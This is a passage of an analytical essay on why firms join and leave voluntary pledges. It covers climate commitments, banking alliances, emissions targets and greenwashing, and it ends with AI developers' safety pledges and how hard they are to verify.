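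Cost probably mattered too. Farmers had plenty of old pasture to plant, so the traders could keep their promise and still buy more soy every year, whereas a bank that stopped lending to oil companies would have lost business immediately. The traders left in 2026, once staying in the moratorium would have cost them their tax benefits, which fits this explanation. That shows why they left, but it is weaker evidence of why the pledge had worked until then.

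Future soy planting in the Amazon may help separate some of these causes. The traders' joint refusal to buy has largely ended, but the satellites, land registers and forest law remain. If farmers start clearing forest for soy again, the threat of exclusion probably prevented much of the clearing before. If they don't, cheap pasture or the law may have been enough to prevent it. It will take several harvests to find out, and the result will be hard to interpret if soy prices change sharply or individual traders keep similar rules.

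## How pledges gain and lose members

Brazil's soy traders kept their pledge for almost 20 years and left the month a state law made membership expensive. Membership records rarely show why a company joined or left, but the timing can make some explanations more likely than others.

### Why pledges grow

Companies often join a pledge because a government is considering a law. In 1993 President Clinton promised to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration looked into tradable emission permits. The electric utilities' trade associations responded by negotiating a voluntary programme, the Climate Challenge, with the US Department of Energy. The department wrote on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation" (quoted in Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental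 Quality*).

A summit can have a similar effect, because it gives companies a reason to announce something. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started with 43 banks on 21 April 2021, the eve of President Biden's climate summit, according to *43 banks launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, a release from UNEP FI, the UN finance initiative that convened it. UNEP FI's membership list from autumn 2024 gives the month in which each of 145 banks signed. Of these, 31 signed in October 2021, just before the UN climate conference in Glasgow. In 2021 as a whole, 97 signed, followed by 26 in 2022, 18 in 2023 and four in 2024.

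It is hard to tell whether companies are imitating one another or responding to the same pressure. Canada's six largest banks all signed in October 2021, perhaps because none wanted to be last, or perhaps because the Glasgow climate summit was approaching. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite research on hospitals which found that the first to adopt a new management method wanted to work more efficiently, while later adopters mainly wanted to look legitimate.

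Pledges also grow because joining requires little at first. A utility in the Climate Challenge chose its own commitment and could leave at any time without penalty. A bank joined the alliance with its chief executive's signature and then had 18 months to set its first targets. The campaign group BankTrack complained in 2021 that this timetable was leisurely and that joining did not oblige a bank to start reducing its fossil fuel finance. When other campaigners reported that members were still financing fossil fuels, UNEP FI replied that it was premature to accuse them of breaking a commitment they had made only months earlier. Members could therefore benefit from the alliance's reputation long before anyone could fairly ask for results.

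A bank that missed its first deadline did not necessarily lose its membership. The autumn 2024 list marks three members as "awaiting targets" more than a year after their targets were due. One of them, KCB of Kenya, was a founding member whose deadline had passed in September 2022.

As a pledge grows, staying outside it can become embarrassing. Nine months after the Climate Challenge's launch ceremony, a non-profit put the utility Virginia Power on a list of America's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. The utility could have answered this criticism by signing, whether or not it then reduced its emissions.

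### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

Delmas and Montes-Sancho examined whether utilities that joined late did less than those that joined at the start. They studied 132 large investor-owned utilities, which produced 75 percent of the American electricity sector's carbon dioxide. Of these, 62 joined at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after helping to negotiate the rules. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined.

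The researchers first used each utility's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to join early, join late or stay out. They then tested whether these likelihoods predicted how much carbon dioxide the utility emitted per megawatt-hour of electricity from 1996 to 2000. They called a group's cooperation substantive if it emitted clearly less than non-members, and symbolic if it did not. They applied these labels to whole groups, so a late joiner that had rebuilt a power station would still have counted as a symbolic cooperator.

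| Compared with the 49 non-members | 62 early joiners | 21 late joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Greener voting record of the state's members of Congress | Yes | No clear difference |
| Membership of the main trade association | More likely | No clear difference |
| Among the four largest sellers in a state | More likely | No clear difference |
| Earlier spending on air pollution control | Higher | Lower |
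| Number of subsidiaries | Higher | Higher |
| Emissions per megawatt-hour, 1996–2000 | Lower | No clear difference |

Early joiners faced more political pressure and were more visible to the public. They also spent more on cases before regulators, which suggests they depended more on regulators' goodwill. Late joiners had spent less on pollution control than even the utilities that stayed out. The level of membership in the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in a state made no clear difference to whether its utilities joined. The utilities' main audience was probably the government, as the theory of forestalling regulation predicts.

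Members as a group did not have clearly lower emissions than non-members. An earlier study by Welch and colleagues also found no clear difference, though it covered only the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that the late joiners' inaction hid the early joiners' real progress.

Their estimate of that progress is too large to take literally. It implies that an average utility that joined early would have cut its emissions from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a fall of 70 percent. They report the fall as 14.1 percent, apparently because they divided it by five years. The utilities in the sample generated 78 percent of their electricity from fossil fuels on average, and could hardly have replaced most of their power stations so quickly.

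A more likely explanation is that many early joiners were cleaner to begin with. The analysis does not include each utility's emission rate before the programme. It accounts for the share of electricity from fossil fuels, but not for whether the fuel was coal or gas. Gas produces much less carbon dioxide than coal, so part of the early joiners' lead could be a selection effect.

The evidence that late joiners did nothing is also weak, because there were only 21 of them. Their estimated emissions were 0.19 tons per megawatt-hour higher than non-members', but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 tons lower to 0.63 tons higher. The study of WasteWise, the EPA's waste programme, had a similar weakness, so neither study shows conclusively that late joiners free-ride.

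Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that late joiners felt safe doing little because the programme already looked like a success. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had promised cuts equal to 45 percent of those the United States had pledged at the 1992 Earth Summit. But seven of the 18 agreements signed after the launch ceremony had already been signed in late 1995, so the announcement cannot explain those seven.

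The early joiners may have tolerated idle members because a voluntary programme covering 60 percent of the industry's emissions is a better argument against a new law than one covering 30 percent. If so, recruiting famous companies first in the hope that others will follow, as the EPA has often done, may attract companies that sign without acting. Delmas and Montes-Sancho recommend levels of membership based on performance, so that a late joiner cannot share the leaders' status just by signing.

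### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance from 2021 to 2025

The alliance had 53 members by July 2021 (UNEP FI, 2021) and 143 by March 2024. It peaked at nearly 150, according to an AFP report carried by TerraDaily. Members had to set their first targets and then add targets for other sectors within 36 months of signing, according to UNEP FI's summary of the commitment. This deadline fell in April 2024 for the founders and in October 2024 for the large group that had joined before the Glasgow climate summit.

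American opposition began well before the departures. In 2022 the attorneys-general of 19 Republican-led states started investigating whether leading American banks were colluding through the alliance to deny finance to fossil fuel companies, according to e-mc2.gr's *The world’s biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis*. The alliance tried to avoid this accusation when it revised its guidelines. BusinessLive's *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines* (2024) describes the revision as a compromise that would require banks to disclose more but not to coordinate.

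On 13 March 2024, UNEP FI (2024) announced that members had voted for the new guidelines, which extended the targets to capital markets business for the first time. This business involves arranging companies' share and bond issues, and for some banks it accounts for more emissions than any other activity.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo followed on 20 December (Rives, 2024), and the six largest American banks had all left by 7 January 2025. Canada's six largest banks left before the end of that month. *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?*, by analysts at ABN AMRO, which belonged to the alliance, calculates that these exits reduced the members' total assets by 22 percent.

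In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. Until then, targets had to be consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Banks could now aim for "well below" 2°C while striving for 1.5°C, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. Targets for 2030 and 2050 became a recommendation. The 2024 edition of UNEP FI's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* states that signatories "will apply" the guidelines, while the later *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* only encourages them to do so. The alliance attributed the vote to "changing external circumstances and member needs", in a statement quoted by Argus Media.

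Triodos, a founding member and Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left the same month in protest at the weaker rules. Its exit fits club theory, in which laxer rules make membership less valuable to a bank that already does what the pledge requires. Counting this departure as a sign of declining commitment would therefore be a mistake.

Banks kept leaving after the alliance loosened its rules. HSBC and Barclays left in July and early August, and UBS (2025) announced its withdrawal on 7 August, saying it still aimed to lead in sustainability. On 27 August the alliance paused its activities and asked members to vote on ending the membership system, according to UNEP FI (2025). Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025. Its guidance remained public, but a new edition replaced references to signatories with references to banks in general, as ESG Dive (2025) reports.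 Banks could still use the guidance to set targets, but there was no longer a list of banks that had promised to set them.

Fund managers had a similar pledge, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. In early December 2024, 11 states sued the largest fund managers, as S&P Global (2025) reports. BlackRock, the largest fund manager in the world, left the initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities shortly afterward.

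### Did the pledge bind, or did belonging become costly?

In *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*, Stegeman (2025), the chief economist of Triodos, takes the departures as proof that voluntary commitments fail once they threaten profits. Another explanation is that the banks left to escape lawsuits and political attacks, which would have hurt them even if the pledge had no effect on their lending.

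The join-or-deliver model predicts that which members leave depends on why they leave. If better checking had made the pledge bind, only members with high costs would leave, so the banks with the most left to do should have left first, whatever their country. Political attacks that turned the reputation gained by joining into a loss would instead make every member better off outside, including those that had done nothing. In that case, the banks most exposed to American politicians should have left, whatever their lending.

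The departures fit the political explanation better. Three of the six American banks joined in April 2021 and three in October 2021, so their deadlines for further targets were six months apart, but all six left within about a month of one another. The later exits of HSBC, Barclays and UBS are even harder to explain with a binding rule, because the alliance had just turned its main requirements into recommendations. All three also have large businesses in the United States.

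Some evidence suggests that the pledge had started to constrain its members. The new rule on capital markets was awkward for Wall Street banks, which earn a lot from arranging bond and share issues, and they left nine months after the vote. The nine North American banks that had joined in October 2021 also left within about three months of their deadline for further targets.

Keeping the pledge was also becoming more expensive. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, which attributes the retreat more to business than to politics, reports that major banks' lending to oil and gas companies rose in 2024 to $869 billion, the most in three years. The ABN AMRO analysts blame the change in American policy, partly because support for oil and gas makes green projects less profitable by comparison. Politics can therefore make a pledge less profitable to keep, in addition to putting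 pressure on the banks that made it.

A bank loses business by keeping a pledge only if the pledge changes what the bank does. Sastry and colleagues found that joining the pledge had no clear effect on euro-area banks' lending up to 2023. If the pledge ever constrained those banks, it probably began to in 2024, and no comparable evidence covers that year.

The vote to loosen the rules doesn't show whether the pledge was leading to real action. Members may have wanted weaker rules because the 1.5°C limit was starting to cost them money. They may also have worried that a shared obligation looks more like a cartel agreement than a recommendation does.

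If the pledge had been holding back profitable lending, a bank's share price should have risen when it left. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks and found that, on average, leaving made no meaningful difference to the share price. Investors tended to react better to exits by American banks than to exits by others, which is consistent with leaving having relieved political pressure on the American banks. On several exit dates, shares in the banks that stayed did worse than expected. Investors may have thought that each departure made the remaining members easier targets, or that it made membership less valuable. Share prices are imperfect evidence, because investors may have expected the exits and adjusted prices in advance.

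According to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, Wells Fargo left the alliance and also abandoned its net zero goal and its 2030 targets, while the other five large American banks that left kept theirs. This is only weak evidence that those five wanted to leave only the alliance. A target that nobody verifies is easy to leave in place, so a bank that had no intention of meeting it might have kept it too.

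The banks' lending after they left would be better evidence of whether the pledge had constrained them. If it had, their loans to oil and gas companies should grow faster after they leave than those of similar banks that stayed until the end. Researchers could also compare banks with equally large American businesses but different amounts of fossil fuel lending. The pledge probably constrained banks if the heavier fossil fuel lenders left sooner, but politics is the better explanation if both groups left at the same time. The most direct evidence would be a bank's internal forecasts, at the time it left, of whether it would meet its 2030 targets, but no outsider has them.

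On the evidence so far, membership probably became a disadvantage before the pledge did much to restrain its members. This explanation is most convincing for the North American banks. It is less certain for the banks that voted to loosen the rules and stayed until the end, because they had less to fear from American states.

Research on a different programme suggests why the alliance lost members so easily. *Join In . . . and Drop Out?* examines why companies stop taking part in CDP, which asks them to disclose environmental data each year. Companies that were more transparent and made more effort were more likely to stay. Making that effort may itself encourage a company to stay, since one that has trained staff and published several years of figures has more to lose by stopping. But companies that intend to stay also have more reason to make the effort, so the link doesn't prove that demanding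 more from members would keep them in.

### Signatories of AI safety pledges

Companies that develop or sell AI have made three prominent joint safety pledges, all at governments' invitation. The Biden administration negotiated the first in 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The third is the White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September 2026.

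| Pledge | Date | Companies joining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 7 |
| | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 15 |
| | July 2024 | Apple | 16 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | 16 |
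| | By early 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | 20 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 6 |

The 2023 commitments grew much as the Climate Challenge did. The first seven signatories included the most visible developers, which had the most to fear from a law. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports that the eight companies that joined in September made many of the same promises. Several, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not known for training the most capable general-purpose models. Promises about the dangers of such models would have required little of them, while the White House announcement associated them with OpenAI and Google. Whether the late signatories also did less depends on how outsiders grade their conduct.

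After that, the AI pledges resemble the banks' alliance less. The alliance more than tripled its membership under one set of rules, whereas the Seoul commitments gained only four members after the summit and the 2023 commitments gained only Apple after the first two months. This may be partly because few companies train frontier models, so a pledge can include most of them on its first day. Governments have also tended to start new pledges instead of adding members to old ones.

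The 2026 accord has fewer signatories than either earlier pledge. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names the six companies, all of which had already signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier pledges but are not on the list. When officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026, CNA named the same six, except that it listed SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. The accord had therefore apparently not grown in its first two months. Two months is too short to tell whether companies outside it will come under pressure to join, as Virginia Power did.

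It would also be harder to notice a company leaving the earlier AI pledges than a bank leaving the banking alliance. A bank had to resign from an organisation that published its member list, and journalists reported the resignations. The 2023 and Seoul commitments are closer to joint announcements, with no membership to renew, so a company could stop acting on them without telling anyone.

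## Corporate climate targets at their deadline, and the charge of greenwashing

Hundreds of companies have let a climate target expire without saying whether they met it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, January 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies' targets for 2020 to the deadline. Most of the companies said they had succeeded. The few that admitted failure faced no measurable penalty.

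### What happened to the targets for 2020

Companies divide their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 comes from a company's own chimneys and vehicles, Scope 2 from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from the rest of its value chain, including suppliers and customers. Jiang and colleagues used companies' answers to CDP's yearly survey to select targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80 percent of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. The companies' Scope 1 emissions alone made up about 5 percent of the world's emissions.

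| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company kept answering the survey but stopped reporting on that target before giving a final result. The sample excludes companies that left the survey, so mergers and bankruptcies probably explain few of the 320 cases. The pandemic doesn't explain most of them either, because only 15 percent happened in 2020.

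Some of these companies had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. On average they had cut emissions about as much as the successful companies, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule. Jiang and colleagues could compare disappeared targets for total emissions with the emissions the companies reported for 2020, and found that 63.2 percent of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320 companies with disappeared targets, about 202 would have missed them. Adding the 88 admitted failures gives 290, or 28 percent of the sample instead of 8.5 percent.

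Counting only admitted failures can make an industry look better than it is. Only two energy companies reported a failed target, but about 39 percent of the sector's companies had a target that disappeared.

### How much the 633 successes are worth

A target counted as achieved if the company told CDP that it was. Jiang and colleagues read the reports of companies with failed targets to make sure that none had succeeded, but they describe no similar search for failures among the 633 reported successes. They found that the successful companies reported larger cuts from measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power than the failed ones did. This is some reassurance, although the companies supplied those figures too.

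The classification also favours success. A company with one achieved target and one that disappeared counts as having achieved its target.

The average target in the sample was a cut of 23.8 percent, which would mean cutting about 2.7 percent a year over ten years or about 5.3 percent a year over five. But as in Canada's ARET programme, the base year could be earlier than the announcement, so a company may have made some of the cuts before it set the target.

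The sample also includes intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output or revenue. A company that cut its emissions per car by 24 percent while making 40 percent more cars would meet such a target, but its total emissions would rise by about 6 percent (0.76 × 1.4 = 1.064).

So the 633 may include many real improvements, but the study can't show how many would have happened without a target. It has no comparison group of similar companies without targets, and the companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others in the survey.

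Companies in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon were less likely to report success, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. This is odd if reported successes are reliable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure to succeed may be more tempted to drop a target than to miss it. They also suggest that companies elsewhere may report successes less accurately.

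### Rewards for announcing, no visible penalty for missing

When companies announced their 2020 targets, the tone of media coverage about their environmental conduct improved, as did their environmental scores from the rating providers MSCI and Asset4. MSCI's ratings of banks similarly rose after the banks joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

Missing a target had no comparable negative effect. Jiang and colleagues compared the 88 failed companies with the successful ones before and after the results came out, and found no significant change in media tone or environmental scores. Among American companies, the number of environmental proposals from shareholders did not change significantly either. Share prices did not clearly react.

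The lack of a penalty might have innocent explanations. Investors could have known from earlier progress reports that a company was going to miss its target, or excused the miss because of the pandemic. They might also have thought the target too ambitious, or emissions unimportant in that industry. Jiang and colleagues tested all four explanations and concluded that none accounted for it. The one exception they found was that MSCI lowered its environmental scores for companies that had missed an unambitious target.

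In the join-or-deliver model, these companies gained reputation (R) when they announced their targets and lost little or nothing when they missed them. Few outsiders noticed a failure, and there were too few cases to tell how those who did would respond. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that these companies had seen how little accountability there was, but they may simply have come from dirtier industries.

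### What share prices suggest about sincerity

The model predicts that most companies will do nothing if outsiders do not punish failure. Investors do not seem to expect every company to do nothing. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) collected 2,417 announcements that 1,260 companies made between 2006 and 2023. They used a language model to identify the relevant news headlines, and it classified 95 of 100 test headlines correctly.

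The abnormal return is how far a company's share price moved beyond what general market movements would predict. From the day before the announcement to three days after it, the average abnormal return was −0.235 percent, a loss of $23.5 million for a company worth $10 billion. However, only 53.5 percent of the reactions were negative.

The earlier study had found no clear share-price reaction to announcements, but it covered only 90 companies. In the larger study, five-day returns had a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points. The standard error of an average is this figure divided by the square root of the number of cases:

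- for 90 companies, 3.9 / √90 ≈ 0.41
- for 2,417 announcements, 3.9 / √2,417 ≈ 0.08

A fall of 0.235 percent is about half the first standard error and three times the second, so only the larger study could have detected it. The finding that failure carries no penalty has the same problem. With 88 failed companies, the average share price would probably have had to move by 0.6 to 0.8 percent to show a real effect with confidence. A large penalty is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

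A fall in the share price suggests that investors expected the target to cost more than it would bring in. Investors who thought the announcement was empty would have had no reason to sell, and might even have welcomed the publicity. To test this, Jiang and colleagues compared companies by how much reason they had given investors to believe them. The fall was 0.62 percentage points larger for companies whose past emissions figures had passed an outside audit, and 0.48 points larger for those with a long record of publishing emissions. It was also larger for companies with better climate scores from MSCI.

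The emissions record partly supports the investors' judgment. After announcing a target, the more credible companies cut their emissions per unit of revenue by almost four times as much as the less credible ones. The direct link between share prices and later cuts is weaker. The third of companies with the worst share-price reactions later cut emissions more than the third with the best. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15 times in 100, or six times in 100 when each company is compared with similar ones that had set no target.

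These results are evidence that some targets come with real spending, but weaker evidence that the targets caused it, because a company may announce a target after deciding to spend the money. The credibility measures and other company characteristics also explain only about 1 percent of the variation in share-price reactions.

Investors also showed little sign of taking near deadlines more seriously than distant ones. The average fall was 0.20 percent for targets due by 2030 and 0.27 percent for later ones. This comparison provides little evidence about verification, because the credibility measures describe a company's record, not whether outsiders could check the particular target.

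Why would managers make costly cuts if investors dislike them and nobody punishes failure? Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations:

- **Protection against regulation.** They looked at 29 events connected with a proposed American rule on climate disclosure. Share prices fell by an average of 0.13 percent at companies that had already announced targets and by 0.62 percent at others. A target may therefore work as a kind of insurance.
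- **Executive pay.** Companies that tied executives' pay to environmental or social goals were more likely to announce targets. They also made clear cuts afterwards, while companies without such pay did not. The difference between the two groups is only suggestive, and a board that cares about emissions may both link pay to them and cut them.

### What greenwashing critics examine

Critics of corporate climate targets look at what a target counts and what it leaves out. In 2022 the UN Secretary-General appointed 17 experts to recommend standards for net zero pledges by companies, cities and regions. The UN High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters* (2022) rejects several common practices. A company should not:

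- limit only the intensity of its emissions, or only part of its value chain
- buy cheap carbon credits instead of cutting its own emissions
- claim to be net zero while investing in new supplies of fossil fuel
- lobby against ambitious climate policy, directly or through a trade association.

The group also wants companies to set short-term targets, plan how they will meet them, and publish verified progress figures that outsiders can compare across companies.

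The objection to lobbying is that a company might meet a promise to halve its own emissions and still do more harm than good by helping to defeat a law that would have applied to its whole industry. The group's chair, Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, calls verification and enforcement of voluntary pledges "challenging" and wants governments to regulate, starting with large corporate emitters.

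Two European organisations, the NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch, apply similar tests to individual companies. The newest edition of their assessment, the NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025), examines how a company tracks its emissions, what targets it sets, how it plans to change its main business, and what it does about the emissions that remain. None of the 20 companies it covers in depth earned either of the two best grades for integrity. The NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026) notes that no company has received the top overall grade in any of the four editions.

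Like those in other scorecards, these grades depend on what companies publish, and the researchers do not audit the figures. The researchers also have to decide how ambitious targets should be. According to Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed by 2030 to keep Paris Agreement alive*, the 2024 edition found that 51 large companies were planning a median cut of about 30 percent by 2030, well below the 43 percent needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. The companies' plans are therefore insufficient as a group, but the comparison does not establish how much any one company should cut, because some industries can cut faster than others.

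The NewClimate Institute recommends adding targets for specific changes in a company's business, partly because emissions totals are hard to interpret. General Motors and Stellantis, for example, have targets for electric vehicle sales. An outsider could compare such a target with vehicle registrations without understanding the company's carbon accounts.

### How certificates can cut emissions on paper

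Renewable energy certificates complicate companies' emissions accounts. The holder of a certificate may claim one unit of renewable electricity, even though the power itself flows into the grid and anyone may use it. Companies can calculate their Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method lets the company count electricity covered by certificates as emitting nothing.

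Suppose a company runs data centres on a grid that emits 400 tons of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour (GWh). In the base year it buys no certificates. By the target year it uses 50% more electricity, but buys certificates from solar parks that were already running.

| | Base year | Target year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 1,000 GWh | 1,500 GWh | +50% |
| Covered by certificates | 0 GWh | 1,300 GWh | |
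| Location-based emissions | 400,000 tons | 600,000 tons | +50% |
| Market-based emissions | 400,000 tons | 80,000 tons | −80% |

The company could truthfully report an 80 percent cut under the market-based rules. But if the solar parks would have produced the same power anyway, the certificates have prevented no emissions.

Companies usually match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year, so solar power generated in June can cover a data centre's consumption on a December night. Some companies want to match them hour by hour instead. If the data centres in the example use half of their electricity in daylight, solar certificates could then cover at most 750 GWh. The other 750 GWh would still count as 300,000 tons of emissions, and the reported cut would shrink from 80 percent to 25 percent. The smaller figure would be closer to the truth, but it would not show whether the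 company had caused anyone to build a new solar park.

In the Monitor's chapter on technology companies, Day, Mooldijk and colleagues (2025) cite Xu and colleagues' finding that yearly matching does little or nothing to clean up the grid. They also report that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft all use market-based accounting for Scope 2, while their location-based emissions rose rapidly between 2019 and 2023.

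The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the standard methods for counting emissions, is revising them, and companies disagree about the changes. Google and Microsoft have proposed matching electricity use with clean energy hour by hour. A group that Amazon and Meta helped to found wants companies to be able to count clean energy they support elsewhere. The revision could make a target easier or harder to meet even if its wording stays the same. Day and colleagues think the companies may have to restate their 2030 targets when the revision is finished.

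### A checklist for a verifiable milestone

A company that promises to "halve our emissions" could meet that promise on paper in several ways, and a complete milestone has to rule out each of them.

The promise needs a measure, because the company might otherwise count emissions per product or buy certificates. It needs a baseline, so that the company can't later choose an unusually dirty year as its starting point. It also needs a scope, or the company could move its dirtiest work to a supplier and report the difference as a cut.

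If a target has a **date**, the company can't keep saying that it is still on the way. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies should also announce in advance when they will publish the result, as they do with earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look. The **data source** matters because an outsider who can't obtain the figures has to take the company's word for them.

These five parts make a target verifiable in principle, but someone still has to verify it. The target should name a **checker** whom the company doesn't control and who must confirm the result, not just approve the plan. There should also be a **consequence** for missing the target. In the join-or-deliver model, the first five parts allow the chance of detection (q) to rise above zero, a checker raises it further, and a consequence raises the loss (L).

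Apple's climate target for 2030 is more specific than most. In 2020, the company promised to become carbon neutral by 2030, partly by cutting emissions by 75 percent. The table's description of the target comes from Day and colleagues.

| Part | What the target should state | Apple's target |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What the company counts, and how | A 75 percent cut in emissions, with market-based accounting for bought electricity and purchased goods |
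| Baseline | The starting year and its figure | 2015, five years before Apple set the target |
| Scope | Which activities it covers | The whole value chain |
| Date | The deadline and the day of publication | 2030, with no day for publishing the result |
| Data source | Which records settle the question | Apple's own emissions reporting |
| Checker | Who confirms the result | None named in the target |
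| Consequence | What happens if the company misses it | None named in the target |

Apple's baseline, scope and deadline are clear, but the measure is the weakest of the parts Apple specified. Its location-based emissions were about the same in 2023 and 2024 as in 2015, so by that method it made hardly any progress. The market-based method could give a very different result, and an auditor who confirmed Apple's arithmetic would not resolve the disagreement between the two methods.

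The location-based figure may be unfair to Apple. It uses the grid's average emissions, so a company that pays for a new solar park gets credit only for the small change in that average. Day and colleagues consider Apple's efforts to get its suppliers to use renewable electricity promising, and the Monitor's researchers rated its overall strategy "moderate", one of the best grades any company received. Apple's target would be most informative if the company stated it under both methods.

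A milestone can meet all seven tests in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "By 31 December 2028 we will cut location-based emissions from all the data centres we own or rent to 20 percent below the 2024 figure of 500,000 tons. By 31 March 2029 we will publish each site's metered electricity use. An auditor appointed by the regulator will check the result, and our directors will lose that year's bonus if we miss the target."

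### Replies to the critics

Companies can reasonably answer that early targets have to be rough. A company making its first pledge may not know what its suppliers emit, and even the official accounting rules are changing. When an earlier edition of the Monitor came out, BusinessGreen asked in *Steep learning curve* whether the conclusions were "overly simplistic". The Monitor's own organisers accept that companies are still experimenting with good practice.

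This is a good argument for modest or provisional numbers, but not for vague definitions. A company that doesn't know how fast it can cut emissions could promise a range of 20 to 30 percent, state its baseline and scope, and explain in advance how it will recalculate the target if the method changes. Outsiders could then see whether a revised target reflected new knowledge or was just easier to meet.

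A harder objection is that checking targets rewards the wrong companies. Suppose one company aims for a 50 percent cut in emissions and achieves 35 percent, while a similar company aims for 10 percent and achieves 12 percent. Only the second has met its target, even though the first has cut almost three times as much. Companies that expect strict checks may therefore choose easy targets, as players did in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment.

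Companies that missed their 2020 targets, however, had cut their emissions less than those that met them, and Jiang and colleagues found no link between a target's ambition and failure. The objection still matters for judging a single company. Outsiders can avoid most of the problem by comparing the size of companies' cuts as well as checking whether they met their targets. MSCI may already do something like this, as it marked down only the companies that missed unambitious targets.

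Criticism may also lead companies to disclose less. Lyon and Maxwell's audit model predicts this for well-regarded companies, and people who see value in aspirational talk worry about it too. The clearest evidence comes from the three missed targets that the media reported, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Over about two weeks around the news articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8 percent more than market movements would predict, and FedEx's fell 4.2 percent more. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. The media reported none of the failures at companies that kept quiet, and none of the 320 cases in which a company's target disappeared.

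Two companies' share prices can fall for many reasons. Admitting failure was usually safe, since 23 of the 26 companies that did so received no media coverage for it. FedEx's admission also helpfully drew attention to the shortage of cleaner aviation fuel, which other companies would also face.

Other evidence suggests that scrutiny doesn't always lead to silence. Companies that received more media coverage of their emissions were more likely to report success and less likely to let a target disappear, although large, well-run companies may attract more coverage anyway. The Monitor's researchers say that some companies dismissed their findings in public while their sustainability staff discussed them constructively in private. A former sustainability chief at a European train operator told them that their recommendations had helped persuade its management to improve how it bought renewable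 electricity. Both accounts come from the critics themselves, so they are weak evidence of how companies usually respond.

Companies would have less incentive to stay silent if silence attracted as much attention as failure. Jiang and colleagues want monitoring organisations to track targets, paying particular attention to those that disappear. These organisations could list every target before its deadline and ask each company for the result. They would need to distinguish companies that had replaced a target with a harder one from those that had stopped reporting, or they would punish some of the companies trying hardest.

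## Scorecards of AI developers' pledges

Anyone can see which AI developers signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but it is harder to find out whether they kept them. Most attempts to grade them rely on what the companies have published.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The White House commitments of 2023 contain eight promises. Companies would "red-team" their models, meaning staff and outside experts would try to make a model do something dangerous. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on what each model can do, where it fails and how they tested it. They would also research AI's risks to society and support work on problems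 such as climate change and cancer.

None of these promises has a deadline or a numerical target. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the first companies undertook them "immediately". The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023), keeps them in effect until regulations cover substantially the same issues. Outsiders therefore have no particular day on which to ask for results, as they would with a promise for 2030, even though an immediate promise sounds stricter. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would do it.

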